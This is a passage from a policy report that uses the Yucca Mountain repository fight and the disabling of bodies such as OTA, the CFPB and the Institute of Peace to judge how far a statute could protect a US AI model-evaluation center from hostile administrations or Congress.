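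Planning two repositories had a political purpose as well as a technical one. Officials were looking for the first site in the West and South and the second mainly in the East and upper Midwest, so that no region would have to take all the waste. The department abandoned that balance in 1986. According to a timeline from the University of Nevada, Reno Libraries, it chose three finalists for the first repository and indefinitely postponed the search for a second. The finalists were Yucca Mountain, the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, and Deaf Smith County in Texas.

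Members from the other 47 states now had little reason to defend a long comparison of the sites. Two of the three finalist states had members in the House leadership, Speaker Jim Wright of Texas and Majority Leader Tom Foley of Washington. Nevada had two representatives and a first-year senator, Harry Reid. J. Bennett Johnston, a Louisiana Democrat who had become chairman of the Senate energy committee that year, came up with the plan to choose Nevada. The Nevada Independent's *From 1987 to 2018, not much changed in Yucca Mountain politics* reports that Johnston had vowed in 1983 to keep the repository out of Louisiana, which was then a possible host.

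The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that House and Senate negotiators settled the matter in private in December 1987. They ruled out Hanford and Deaf Smith County, even if Yucca Mountain proved unsuitable, unless Congress specifically approved them again. The change went into that year's budget reconciliation act, so a member who opposed it would have had to vote against the whole budget agreement. Ronald Reagan signed the act on December 22.

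Nevadans still call it the "Screw Nevada bill". Bob Halstead, who then advised Wisconsin's members of Congress and later ran Nevada's campaign against the repository, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that it came out of "a smoke-filled room". Richard Bryan, then Nevada's governor, had already been fighting the three-way comparison. Reno News & Review's *Screw Nevada* (2011) describes the decision to end that comparison as a betrayal of everything the states had been promised, and traces the intensity of Nevada's later opposition to that decision.

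Congress had reasonable grounds for the decision. A detailed study of each site would have cost more than a billion dollars, and the department's 1986 analysis had ranked Yucca Mountain first of five. But that ranking used preliminary data, and studying three sites in depth would have left two in reserve if Yucca Mountain proved unsuitable.

The 1987 amendments eliminated the backup sites. Under the U.S. Code's *Part E*, the department had 90 days to end its work at every other candidate site, and it may not begin site work for a second repository without a new act. The Texas Observer (1988) pointed out that if Yucca Mountain failed, the department would have to ask Congress for further instructions. The law also prevents the department from building a temporary storage site unless the repository is making progress. Congress wanted to assure the hosts of temporary storage that the waste would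 eventually leave, but that condition meant that stopping the repository would also stop federal storage.

Congress offered to compensate Nevada if the state gave up its right to object, with $10 million a year before the repository opened and $20 million a year afterwards, but Nevada never accepted.

### The 1998 deadline and Nevada's objection

The department was still studying the mountain when the 1998 deadline passed, and power companies began suing the department for the cost of storing fuel it had promised to take.

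President George W. Bush recommended the site to Congress on February 15, 2002. Governor Kenny Guinn filed Nevada's objection on April 8, which would have ended the project unless Congress overrode it within 90 days of continuous session. According to *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* (Holt, 2021), a history written for Congress, the House passed a resolution overriding the objection by 306 to 117 in May. In July, the Senate voted 60 to 39 to take up the resolution and then passed it by voice vote. Bush signed it on July 23.

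Nevada's objection was the strongest formal power the 1982 act gave a host state, and Congress overrode it in less than four months. Nevada could no longer expect to win a direct vote on the site, so its supporters had to find ways to stop the project without one.

The department applied to the NRC for a license on June 3, 2008. It expected to open the repository in 2020, 22 years late.

### The attempt to withdraw the application

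In his first budget, Barack Obama requested money to continue licensing in fiscal 2010, although his administration had decided that the repository should not open. In his next budget, he requested no money for licensing and proposed closing the office that ran the program. On March 3, 2010, the department asked the NRC for permission to withdraw its application "with prejudice", which would have prevented any later administration from resubmitting it.

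The department argued that the repository was unworkable because Nevada would keep opposing it, not that the site was unsafe. It also said the energy secretary had broad authority to make policy on nuclear waste. The NRC's licensing board refused the request in June. It ruled that the 1982 act required the commission to judge the application on its merits, so the department could not end the review just because it now preferred another policy. The commissioners split evenly on the appeal in September 2011, which left the board's ruling in place.

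The application therefore survived, but nobody was working on it. The NRC stopped its review, citing "budgetary limitations". Congress had given the department's program no money for fiscal 2011, and the department had already shut it down.

### What the Aiken County ruling could enforce

Under the statute, the NRC should have finished its review by June 2011, according to the American College of Environmental Lawyers (2013). Several governments with an interest in the repository sued to make the NRC continue, including Aiken County, South Carolina, which is next to a nuclear weapons plant that stores high-level waste, and Nye County, Nevada, where Yucca Mountain is.

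On August 13, 2013, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the petitioners and issued a writ of mandamus, a rare order that compels officials to perform a legal duty. Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the Supreme Court five years later, wrote the opinion in *In re Aiken County* and treated the case as a question of how far the executive branch may disregard a statute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had argued that Congress had not provided enough money to finish the review and might never do so. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, the majority rejected this argument and also held that disagreement with Congress's choice of site was not a lawful reason to stop. The commission had at least $11.1 million left from earlier years and had to spend it on the review. Chief Judge Merrick Garland dissented, arguing that this was too little money to accomplish anything useful.

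The NRC's staff finished their safety report in January 2015. They found that the department's design would meet the safety standards for a million years after the repository closed. This was more than Garland had expected from the money, and supporters of the site still cite the finding. But the staff also advised the commission not to authorize construction until the department had secured the land and water rights and a further environmental study was complete. The NRC completed that study in 2016.

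In June 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent $376 on the court's order and had only $208,718 left (NRC, 2025). It has estimated that it needs about $330 million more to complete the review, and the department would need some $1.9 billion to defend its application.

Under the ruling, if a law required an AI evaluator to test certain models and the evaluator still had money to do so, a hostile administration could not lawfully tell it to stop. But the court could not order Congress to provide more, so the agency's duty was enforceable only until the money ran out.

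### Stopping the project without repealing the law

Nevada rarely won its lawsuits outright, but they made the project slower and harder to license. In 2004 a federal appeals court rejected the state's constitutional challenge to the choice of site but struck down a rule that required the department to prove the repository safe for only 10,000 years. Regulators later extended the period to a million years. The state also prepared 219 technical and safety objections for the licensing hearings, and the NRC expected to hear as many as 300 from all parties.

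Congress chose the site in 1987 without settling who would control the land or supply the water needed to build the repository. The need for state water permits gave Nevada a second way to delay construction. In 2000 the state engineer, who allocates Nevada's groundwater, refused to grant the department permanent water rights. The department also needed Congress to withdraw the land from other public uses and place it under the department's sole control. The House passed a bill to do this in 2018, and a House committee approved another in 2019, but neither became law.

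Nevada's growing influence in the Senate probably mattered most. Harry Reid, a first-year senator when Congress chose Nevada, became majority leader in 2007. During the Obama years, the House voted repeatedly to restore the project's funding, while the Senate removed it. Congress had picked Nevada partly because the state was politically weak in 1987, but the project would take decades, and a state's political strength can change in that time.

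Appointments also helped. In 2009 Obama made Gregory Jaczko, who had once worked for Reid, chairman of the NRC. In 2010, before the commissioners had ruled on the department's appeal, Jaczko told the agency's staff to start closing down the review. The licensing board's decision was still in force, but the chairman controlled much of the staff's daily work.

Appropriations finally stopped the project because opponents only had to keep its funding out of the annual spending bill, which a single chamber could do. Donald Trump requested about $423 million for the department and the NRC over fiscal years 2018 to 2020, and Congress provided none of it. By then Reid had retired and Republicans controlled the Senate, so Reid's leadership cannot be the whole explanation. One of the Republicans' most vulnerable seats in 2018 was in Nevada, which may have made party leaders reluctant to push for the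 funding. After Democrats took the House in 2019, the House Appropriations Committee also voted against it. Trump stopped requesting the money in 2020, an election year.

None of these methods removed Yucca Mountain from the law. Nevada's members introduced repeal bills in 2018, 2019 and 2024, but Congress enacted none of them. Most states that store nuclear waste want it moved, so their members had little reason to give up the only destination named in law. Opponents needed only one chamber to block funding, which stopped the project, but repeal required both chambers and a president's signature.

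### What the stalemate has cost

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* puts spending on the first repository at $7.53 billion from 1983 to September 2025. That figure includes some early work at other sites. The whole waste program has spent $11.5 billion.

Damages paid to power companies already exceed both sums. The government had paid $12.2 billion by September 30, 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), and expects to pay another $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion. It paid about $3.6 billion of the $12.2 billion in the last five years, or roughly $2 million a day. Even the $38.6 billion estimate assumes that Congress will amend the 1982 act to allow temporary storage and then fund that storage.

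The choice of a single site did not cause all of these damages. The department would probably have missed the 1998 deadline even with three candidates, and it might have faced equally determined opposition in Texas or Washington. But a second site already under study would have given it an alternative in 2010, before most of the damages had accrued.

Congress can ignore this cost when it writes the budget because the damages come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent account for claims against the government that needs no annual vote. A senator who cut $100 million from the repository's budget could count it as a saving, even though the Treasury would pay the resulting claims.

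The fee that was supposed to pay for the repository has also stopped. Power companies had been paying about $750 million a year, and in 2010 they and state utility regulators sued to end the charge because the government no longer had a disposal program. The department defended the fee largely with cost estimates for Yucca Mountain, the site it had just called unworkable. When a court ordered it to reassess the fee, the department projected outcomes ranging from a $2 trillion shortfall to a $5 trillion surplus. In November 2013 the court called that range "so large as to be absolutely useless" and ordered the department to stop collecting the fee, which ended in May 2014.

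The money already collected remains in the Nuclear Waste Fund, which held $51.4 billion in September 2025. The fund earned about $1.9 billion that fiscal year, mostly in interest, while the whole program spent $22 million. The government may not use the fund to pay the damages, because a court ruled in 2002 that the fees are only for waste disposal. Spending on disposal also requires an appropriation from Congress, so the dedicated fee did not protect the program from appropriators who opposed it. The June 2026 draft on CAISI avoids this weakness by letting the center spend its fees without a further vote.

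### A new search under the old law

The federal government now wants to put the waste somewhere else. For fiscal 2026, it requested money for guards and maintenance at Yucca Mountain, oversight of the fund and storage of the old licensing data, but not for the repository itself (Department of Energy, 2025).

On January 28, 2026, the department invited states to bid for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses". These could make and recycle fuel and dispose of the waste, and might also include reactors and data centers. Twenty-six states applied. In July the department chose Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah as the first contenders, and estimated that the campuses could bring nearly 25,000 jobs and up to $50 billion in investment, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *‘Yucca Mountain is dead’*. Nevada's Republican governor and Democratic senators welcomed the news.

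On December 1 the department said it was drafting host agreements with Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah. Idaho is still negotiating. Its governor has told the energy secretary that he will not accept disposal of spent fuel above the aquifer in eastern Idaho, as Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus, but Idaho not named* (2026) reports. West Virginia joined the talks in September. Its officials had offered a quarry near Harpers Ferry without first telling local residents, and the governor soon withdrew from the talks after they objected (Homeland Security Newswire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse*).

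Inviting bids is a sensible response to what happened in Nevada, but the 1987 law is still an obstacle. In April Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee that he would probably need to work with Congress on the statute (Bloomberg Government's *DOE’s Wright Says He’ll Work With Congress on Nuclear Waste Law* (2026)). In the summer a department spokesperson said that the "Yucca Mountain exclusivity clause" would need to change (Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’*). A company wants to bury waste in deep horizontal boreholes at the Oklahoma campus, but Congress would have to legislate before the campus could go ahead, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma among 3 states chosen for nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026).

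In August Nevada's senators, Jacky Rosen and Catherine Cortez Masto, introduced another repeal bill, the Jobs, Not Waste Act. Portuondo (2026), in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*, notes that it fits the White House's plan. Repeal has probably never had better prospects, since the president and the state now want the same thing and other states are competing for the work. Repeal would remove the obstacle, but the department would still need authority and money to build a repository elsewhere, and a host state would want assurance that a later Congress would keep the bargain.

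Hosts will also have less independent advice. In July 2025 the Trump administration dismissed seven of the eight members of the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, which checks the department's scientific work on waste, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025*. Congress created the board in the same 1987 amendments in which it chose Nevada, and the dismissals did not change the board's statute.

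### Why New Mexico's repository opened

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant has buried radioactive waste in salt beds near Carlsbad, New Mexico, since 1999. Congress set that location by law too, in a 1979 act authorizing the plant in the southeast of the state. Naming a site in law does not always lead to failure.

Carlsbad and Yucca Mountain both had local support, although local consent is the usual explanation for their different outcomes. Carlsbad's potash mines were losing jobs in the early 1970s, and the town's leaders invited the government to examine the area's salt beds. Nye County, where Yucca Mountain is located, went to court to keep the licensing review going. The main opposition to Yucca Mountain came from the state government and from Las Vegas, where most Nevadans live.

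New Mexico's government also resisted, but it bargained. It sued in 1981 and settled for a formal role in reviewing the project. It sued again in 1991, when the Energy Department tried to open the plant without an act of Congress transferring the land, and won. The department then needed that act, so the state's members of Congress could seek conditions in return for their support. The 1992 law they obtained banned spent fuel and high-level waste from the plant, limited the amount of other waste, required the Environmental Protection Agency to certify the site, and authorized payments to the state of $20 million a year.

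Nevada could not have made the same bargain, because Yucca Mountain was meant to hold the most dangerous material. The New Mexico plant takes waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements from nuclear weapons work. Most of that waste is much less radioactive than spent fuel, so Congress could exclude the most dangerous material and still have a useful facility.

Later projects in New Mexico and Texas support this explanation, because the states accepted one kind of waste and refused another in almost the same place. A group of local governments offered the company Holtec 1,000 acres near the Carlsbad plant for temporary storage of spent fuel, and New Mexico sued to stop the project. Texas has a disposal site for low-level waste near Andrews, and in 2011 its legislature let other states use part of the space. In 2021, when a company wanted to store spent fuel there, Texas banned such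 storage. The NRC licensed both storage projects, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court overturned a ruling against the Texas license. Even so, the developers do not plan to build over the states' objections.

| Project | Waste | Local governments | State government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, New Mexico | Weapons waste, no spent fuel | In favor | Sued, then bargained | Open since 1999 |
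| Low-level waste site, Texas | Low-level waste | In favor | In favor | Open since 2011 |
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Spent fuel and high-level waste | Nye County in favor | Opposed | Never built |
| Holtec storage, New Mexico | Spent fuel | In favor | Opposed | Licensed, then canceled |
| Storage near Andrews, Texas | Spent fuel | Divided | Opposed | Licensed, not built |

Five projects spanning 50 years of changing state politics are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that a narrow mission matters more than the consent of the nearest town, mainly because it gives a state government terms it can accept. A state can bargain for those terms as long as Congress still needs something from it, but in 1987 Congress chose Nevada before offering it money.

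Relying on a single site is a weakness even when its host accepts it. In 2014 a drum of waste burst underground at the New Mexico plant and released radiation, and the department stopped burying waste there for almost three years. The country had no other repository for weapons waste, so shipments had to wait at the laboratories that produced it.

### How far the comparison applies to an AI test site

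An AI test site would give its neighbors much less to fear than a nuclear waste repository. They might object to its use of power and water, as people near large data centers do, but it would not leave them with material that stays dangerous for thousands of years. Most governors would be glad to have it. It would also be much cheaper to move, because an evaluator could take its staff, tests and computers to another building, while the department's studies of Yucca Mountain's rock are of little use anywhere else. Approved rooms for classified work would be the hardest part to replace.

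The opponents would therefore be different, perhaps developers that dislike the tests, a department that wanted to host them, or a congressional committee that had lost control of them. But they could use some of the methods that worked against Yucca Mountain. If an act tied CAISI to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, opponents would only need to block the money for that site or put an unsympathetic official in charge there to obstruct the tests, even if another laboratory had suitable empty rooms.

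The most damaging part of the 1987 law was its ban on work at other sites. Congress could have told the department to start with Yucca Mountain and let it keep studying Hanford and Deaf Smith County. Nevada would still have fought the repository, but blocking it would not have stopped the whole program. An AI law could likewise name a first site and let the evaluator use others.

Delay would also do harm sooner at an AI testing laboratory than it does with nuclear waste. Spent fuel can stay in steel and concrete casks for decades at little risk, which is one reason Congress has been able to leave the dispute unsettled since 2010. A developer can release a new model within weeks of finishing it, so if a dispute over the site closed the laboratory for even a year, several generations of models could reach the public untested.

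## Statutory bodies disabled without repeal

Congress stopped the Yucca Mountain project by withholding money, while the law naming the site stayed in force. Since 1995, Congress and presidents have also disabled several oversight and advisory bodies without repealing their founding acts. They cut off money, emptied boards, ordered staff to stop work and, in one case, took over a headquarters with the help of the police. A statute still gives some protection. Agencies created by statute are about half as likely to be closed as those created by executive action, but that figure excludes most of these other methods because it counts only closures.

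### How often agencies end

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) objects that Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study of American agencies compared those of 1923 with those of 1973, and so missed every agency created and abolished in between. Political scientists had long believed that agencies almost never end, and Kaufman found that only 27 of the 421 he examined had done so.

Lewis instead used the US Government Manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis's article gives this share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, which is also the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

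Lewis then estimated what affects an agency's hazard rate, the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted that long. The model controls for unemployment, war, the agency's size and whether its founders meant it to be temporary. Agencies created by statute had about half the hazard rate of those created by executive action. If 2% of statutory agencies and 4% of executive-made ones ended each year, about 67% of the statutory agencies and 44% of the executive-made ones would remain after 20 years. A larger budget made no clear difference.

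Politics mattered as much as legal form. The hazard was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created, and it roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the White House. It rose most when full control switched from one party to the other. Lewis adds the separate effects and reports an increase of 236% for this case, but effects multiply in this kind of model, so the published coefficients imply nearly five times the risk.

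These figures do not prove that a statute itself protects an agency. Popular agencies probably get statutes more easily, and they would last longer even without them. The sample also leaves out advisory bodies and research institutions, the bodies most similar to an AI evaluator. An agency's work also often continues after the agency is abolished. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation.

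Programs are as vulnerable as agencies to being ended or cut. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell 2010) followed every federal domestic program established between 1971 and 2003, separating those that Congress ended from those it restructured or whose funding it changed substantially. All of these outcomes were common. A Congress was most likely to end, alter or cut a program when its party makeup differed sharply from that of the Congress that had created it. This finding may apply to CAISI better than Lewis's does, because CAISI is a small center inside NIST and so is more like a program than an agency. But a program can also end because it has done its job, and changes in party control cannot explain all such cases.

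In Britain between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, and meeting performance targets did not make an agency safer. Some agencies that depended less on the annual budget were better protected.

Lewis's conclusion challenges the theories of Moe and of McCubbins and colleagues, which assume that an agency's structure lasts. If a later majority can easily end the agency, its structure is a weak commitment. Lewis suggests that detailed duties, procedures or budget arrangements may bind later majorities better.

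The main limit of Lewis's work here is its definition of an ending. Lewis counts an agency as ended if it disappears with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change. By that test, CAISI survived 2025 because it stayed at NIST. An agency with an empty board or idle staff would also count as surviving.

### Money: the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. The office belonged to the legislative branch, so no president could dismiss its director. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. Over 23 years it produced about 750 studies, on subjects from missile defense to genetic testing.

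Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own budget first. OTA cost about $22 million a year, small for a federal office but more than twice what CAISI receives now. Some Republicans also thought its reports favored Democrats, and members of both parties complained that they arrived too late to affect votes. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, led an effort to save the office, but the final spending bill provided only enough money to close it. It shut on September 29, 1995.

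The Technology Assessment Act is still in the US Code and already authorizes funding for the office, so supporters do not need a new act to reopen it. Their attempts to secure the money have failed. In 2018 Mark Takano, a California Democrat, asked the House for $2.5 million to restart the office and lost by 195 votes to 217. The House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million the next year, but the final budget left it out.

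By then Congress had other sources of advice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. In a report that Congress had requested, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended building up existing offices like GAO instead of reviving OTA. OTA's specialist staff had scattered more than 20 years earlier, though Takano's side could argue that GAO's auditors were a poor substitute for them.

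No court ruled on the closure, because Congress may decline to fund an office it has created. The bipartisan board, designed to keep one party from capturing the office's studies, could not prevent the closure because it had no say over the appropriation.

### Vacant seats: the privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews government surveillance and has no power over private companies. Congress gave it five members from both parties, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for six-year terms. The board needs a quorum of three members to act.

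In January 2025 Donald Trump removed two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The chair was already due to leave, so the removals left the board with one Republican member and no quorum. The Record reported that the board could no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue work that the members had already approved. The board kept its offices and employees but could not start an inquiry into a new surveillance program.

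LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 a district judge ruled their removal unlawful. Six weeks later an appeals court suspended that decision. In the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three judges found that the board's statute does not expressly limit the president's power to remove members. Courts have sometimes inferred such a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases, and this board only analyzes and advises.

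LeBlanc and Felten also argued that their removal left the board unable to perform its legal duties. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about other boards and had still let the removals stand while the lawsuits continued. Members of Congress later supported the two men, warning that a president with this power could remove members until the board lacked a quorum, "crippling the Board and hampering congressional oversight", according to Senator Wyden's office (2025).

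The appeals court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, a summary of the litigation). The hearing took place in November 2026. The members' lawyer argued that Congress had shown it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a clause saying that members served at the president's pleasure (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). These changes are reasonable evidence of what Congress meant, but the judges who suspended the first ruling wanted an explicit limit on removal, and deleting the clause did not create one.

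Winning the case would not return Felten to the board, because his term ended in January 2026, including the extra year the law allows while a member awaits a successor. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. If he rejoined a board with one other member, it would still be one member short of a quorum.

Some bodies can continue part of their work without a quorum. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, regained its quorum in January 2026 when two new members took office. In its first published decision afterwards, the Board confirmed that its regional directors may keep using delegated powers if it loses its quorum again, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026). Regional staff can therefore keep working even when the Board cannot hear appeals.

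The Consumer Product Safety Commission used delegation more aggressively. Its statute requires three commissioners for a quorum, or two for up to six months. In August 2025, the two remaining commissioners delegated nearly all of the agency's authority to the chairman. Mondaq's *No Quorum No More?* (2026) reports that he had since run the agency alone for nearly a year. Delegation kept the agency open but defeated the purpose of having five commissioners. An AI evaluator with a board would face the same choice, though its act could let staff continue tests without a quorum and reserve only major decisions for the board.

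### Stop-work orders: the consumer bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crisis and tried to protect it in two ways. The president could remove its single director only for cause, and its money came from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so that no appropriations committee could cut off its funding.

The Supreme Court struck down the first protection in *Seila Law v. CFPB* in 2020, one of the rulings that Ballotpedia describes as narrowing Congress's power to create independent agencies. Trump therefore needed no reason to dismiss the director, Rohit Chopra, in February 2025. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became acting head. He told employees to stop almost all work, closed the headquarters and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter.

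Employees' unions and consumer groups sued, and in March Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the administration not to dismantle the bureau while the case continued. In April an appeals court let managers lay off workers whom they had individually judged unnecessary for the bureau's legal duties. Within days the bureau sent dismissal notices to nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. Jackson blocked the layoffs, and later that month the appeals court restored the full ban on layoffs.

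The bureau's detailed statute requires it to collect consumer complaints, run a toll-free number and maintain offices for groups such as military families and older people. Jackson could therefore ask whether 200 people were enough to do those jobs. If a law required only that a center "evaluate frontier models," a judge would have much less to measure, because a staff of three could technically comply by evaluating them poorly. The 27 duties in the June 2026 draft might at least make it harder to lay off nearly all of CAISI's staff.

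In August 2025 an appeals court panel ruled two to one against the plaintiffs. It held that employees must take complaints about lost jobs to the agencies that hear civil service disputes, and that the other plaintiffs had not identified a single final decision to close the bureau that a court could review. This reasoning is a serious problem for any statutory body, because officials can shut one down through many small instructions without issuing a closure order. In December 2025 the full appeals court set the panel's ruling aside and agreed to rehear the case.

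The administration also challenged the second protection, the bureau's funding. The statute lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and in November 2025 the administration argued that there were none because the central bank was losing money. Jackson rejected the argument on December 30, and Vought requested $145 million the next month. A July 2025 budget law had already cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

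Independent funding kept appropriators from closing the bureau, but it also meant the bureau received money only if its own head requested it. The fee provision in the CAISI draft has a similar weakness, because a director who wanted a smaller center could set the fees very low.

### Leadership and building: the Institute of Peace

The United States Institute of Peace had more legal separation from the president than the privacy board or the consumer bureau. Congress established it in 1984 as an independent nonprofit corporation to study and help resolve foreign conflicts, and it has its own headquarters near the National Mall. By law, the president may remove a board member only for reasons such as a felony conviction or persistent neglect of duty, or on the recommendation of eight board members or of certain congressional committees.

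On February 19, 2025, President Trump ordered the United States Institute of Peace to shrink to the minimum the law required. In March the White House dismissed most of the board by email, leaving three members who sat on it because of their government posts, including the secretaries of state and defense. These three replaced the institute's president, George Moose. Staff refused to admit the new leadership, which entered the building on March 17 with help from the Washington police. The new leadership then dismissed nearly all the employees and transferred the headquarters to the government's property agency.

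The former board members sued the day after the police came, but Judge Beryl Howell declined to intervene immediately. On May 19 Howell ruled that the removals were unlawful and that everything the new leaders had done, including the transfer of the building, was void. Moose and some of the staff returned that week. On June 27 an appeals court suspended the ruling, reasoning that the institute's work abroad probably involves executive power, which the president must control. The administration took the institute back and dismissed the staff again in July. In December 2025 the State Department added Trump's name to the institute's, although the institute's statute still uses the old name.

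Owning a building did not protect the institute, because whoever controlled the board controlled the building. Being a separate corporation may even have sped up the takeover, since the institute's employees lacked some of the job protections that civil servants have. The institute's statute had an explicit removal clause, which the privacy board's statute lacked, but the clause kept the institute under its own leaders for only about five more weeks.

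### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The strongest protection Congress used to give an agency was a rule that the president could not dismiss its leaders over policy. That rule rested on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The FTC's five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and its statute lets the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

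In March 2025 Trump dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won in the lower courts, which had to follow *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

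Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who answers to voters for how officials use it and can control those officials only if he can dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court, so its commissioners use executive power. Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the 1935 decision when it designed many other agencies. Roberts replied that agencies free of the president often become more subservient to Congress.

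Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, argued that the Constitution does not specifically address removal, that the founders disagreed about it, and that the decision upsets more than a century of practice. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, shared the dissent's practical concern that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had known that the president would control them. Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto to take the powers back, because few presidents would agree to lose them.

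The president can now probably fire members of dozens of commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the justices found that the administration had not given Fed governor Lisa Cook a chance to answer the accusations against her. They also upheld for-cause protection for Fed governors because of the central bank's distinct history (Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*), but no AI evaluator has a comparable history.

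In the ruling, the justices left open whether the president must be free to dismiss officers who use no executive power. An AI evaluator that only tested models by agreement and published reports might be exempt, but one that licensed auditors or suspended releases almost certainly would not be. This creates a tradeoff between a body's power over developers and its independence from the president. Even a purely advisory body might not be exempt. The D.C. Circuit treated members of the privacy board as officers whom the president must normally be free to dismiss, although they only advise.

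The ruling also does not settle the legal status of lower officials appointed by a department head. CAISI's director would be one of them under the June 2026 draft, which has the commerce secretary make the appointment. In the past, Congress could limit the grounds for removing such officials. If it still can, a fixed term might have protected Collin Burns, whom officials pushed out after four days. But the Congressional Research Service notes that Slaughter's case raises doubts about such limits, and about whether the president may dismiss these officials directly.

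Finally, the reasoning probably does not reach legislative-branch offices such as the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), because it concerns people who carry out the law for the president. Congress could put an evaluator in the legislative branch and choose its director. The office could not license or punish anyone, because Congress's agents may not execute the law. Developers could also refuse to cooperate unless a statute required them to. The office would depend entirely on Congress, which closed OTA.

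Congress can still slow a president down by requiring Senate confirmation, a quorum or a supermajority vote. But these rules are better at preventing unwanted action than at forcing an agency to act, so they would do little for an evaluator whose opponents want it to do nothing. The courts are still working out how far the Slaughter ruling extends. *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that an appeals panel considered removals at two small boards in November.

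### What the lawsuits achieved

Supporters of a statute can fairly reply that employees, members and consumer groups could sue because Congress had given these bodies duties, terms or money. Some of their suits delayed the administration's actions. Most of the CFPB's staff kept their jobs through the end of 2025 because of Jackson's order, and Lisa Cook stayed at the Federal Reserve throughout her case. Recipients of public money have also sued. The National Endowment for Democracy, a nonprofit that supports democratic groups abroad, sued when the administration withheld part of the funding Congress had provided, and a judge ordered its release in August 2025.

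A body created by executive order would likely have much less legal protection. Its employees might still challenge their dismissals under civil service law, and its contractors could sue over unpaid bills, but nobody could legally force the government to keep the office open. The June 2026 order on frontier models explicitly gives no one a right to enforce it.

Courts were more willing to keep staff at work or money flowing than to reinstate dismissed leaders. When the D.C. Circuit suspended the privacy board ruling, it relied on the Supreme Court's view that letting a removed official keep exercising power harms the government more than keeping the official out harms the official. The privacy board's members and the Institute of Peace both won at first but lost control again within about six weeks.

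| Protection | Result | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Founding act | Held, but did not keep the body working | All four bodies |
| Bipartisan oversight board | Failed against a hostile Congress | OTA |
| Fixed terms without an explicit removal limit | Failed while the appeal ran | Privacy board |
| Explicit limits on removal | Failed | FTC, CFPB, Institute of Peace (on appeal) |
| Explicit limits on removal, with a distinct history | Held | Federal Reserve |
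| Funding outside appropriations | Held in part | CFPB |
| Detailed duties | Delayed mass layoffs | CFPB |
| Separate corporation and building | Failed while the appeal ran | Institute of Peace |

An AI evaluator might have fewer potential plaintiffs to defend it than the CFPB did. Consumers who lose the CFPB's help with a bank can point to a direct injury, but someone who fears that an untested model will help a terrorist usually cannot show a personal and imminent harm. Individual members of Congress generally cannot sue over an agency's neglect. Developers would have a clear interest in suing only if they needed the evaluator's approval to sell a model, and even then they might prefer to ask Congress to remove the requirement. The remaining plaintiffs would be the evaluator's own staff, but the CFPB panel would have sent employees' claims to the civil service agencies.

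## Laws that set a procedure or an expiry date

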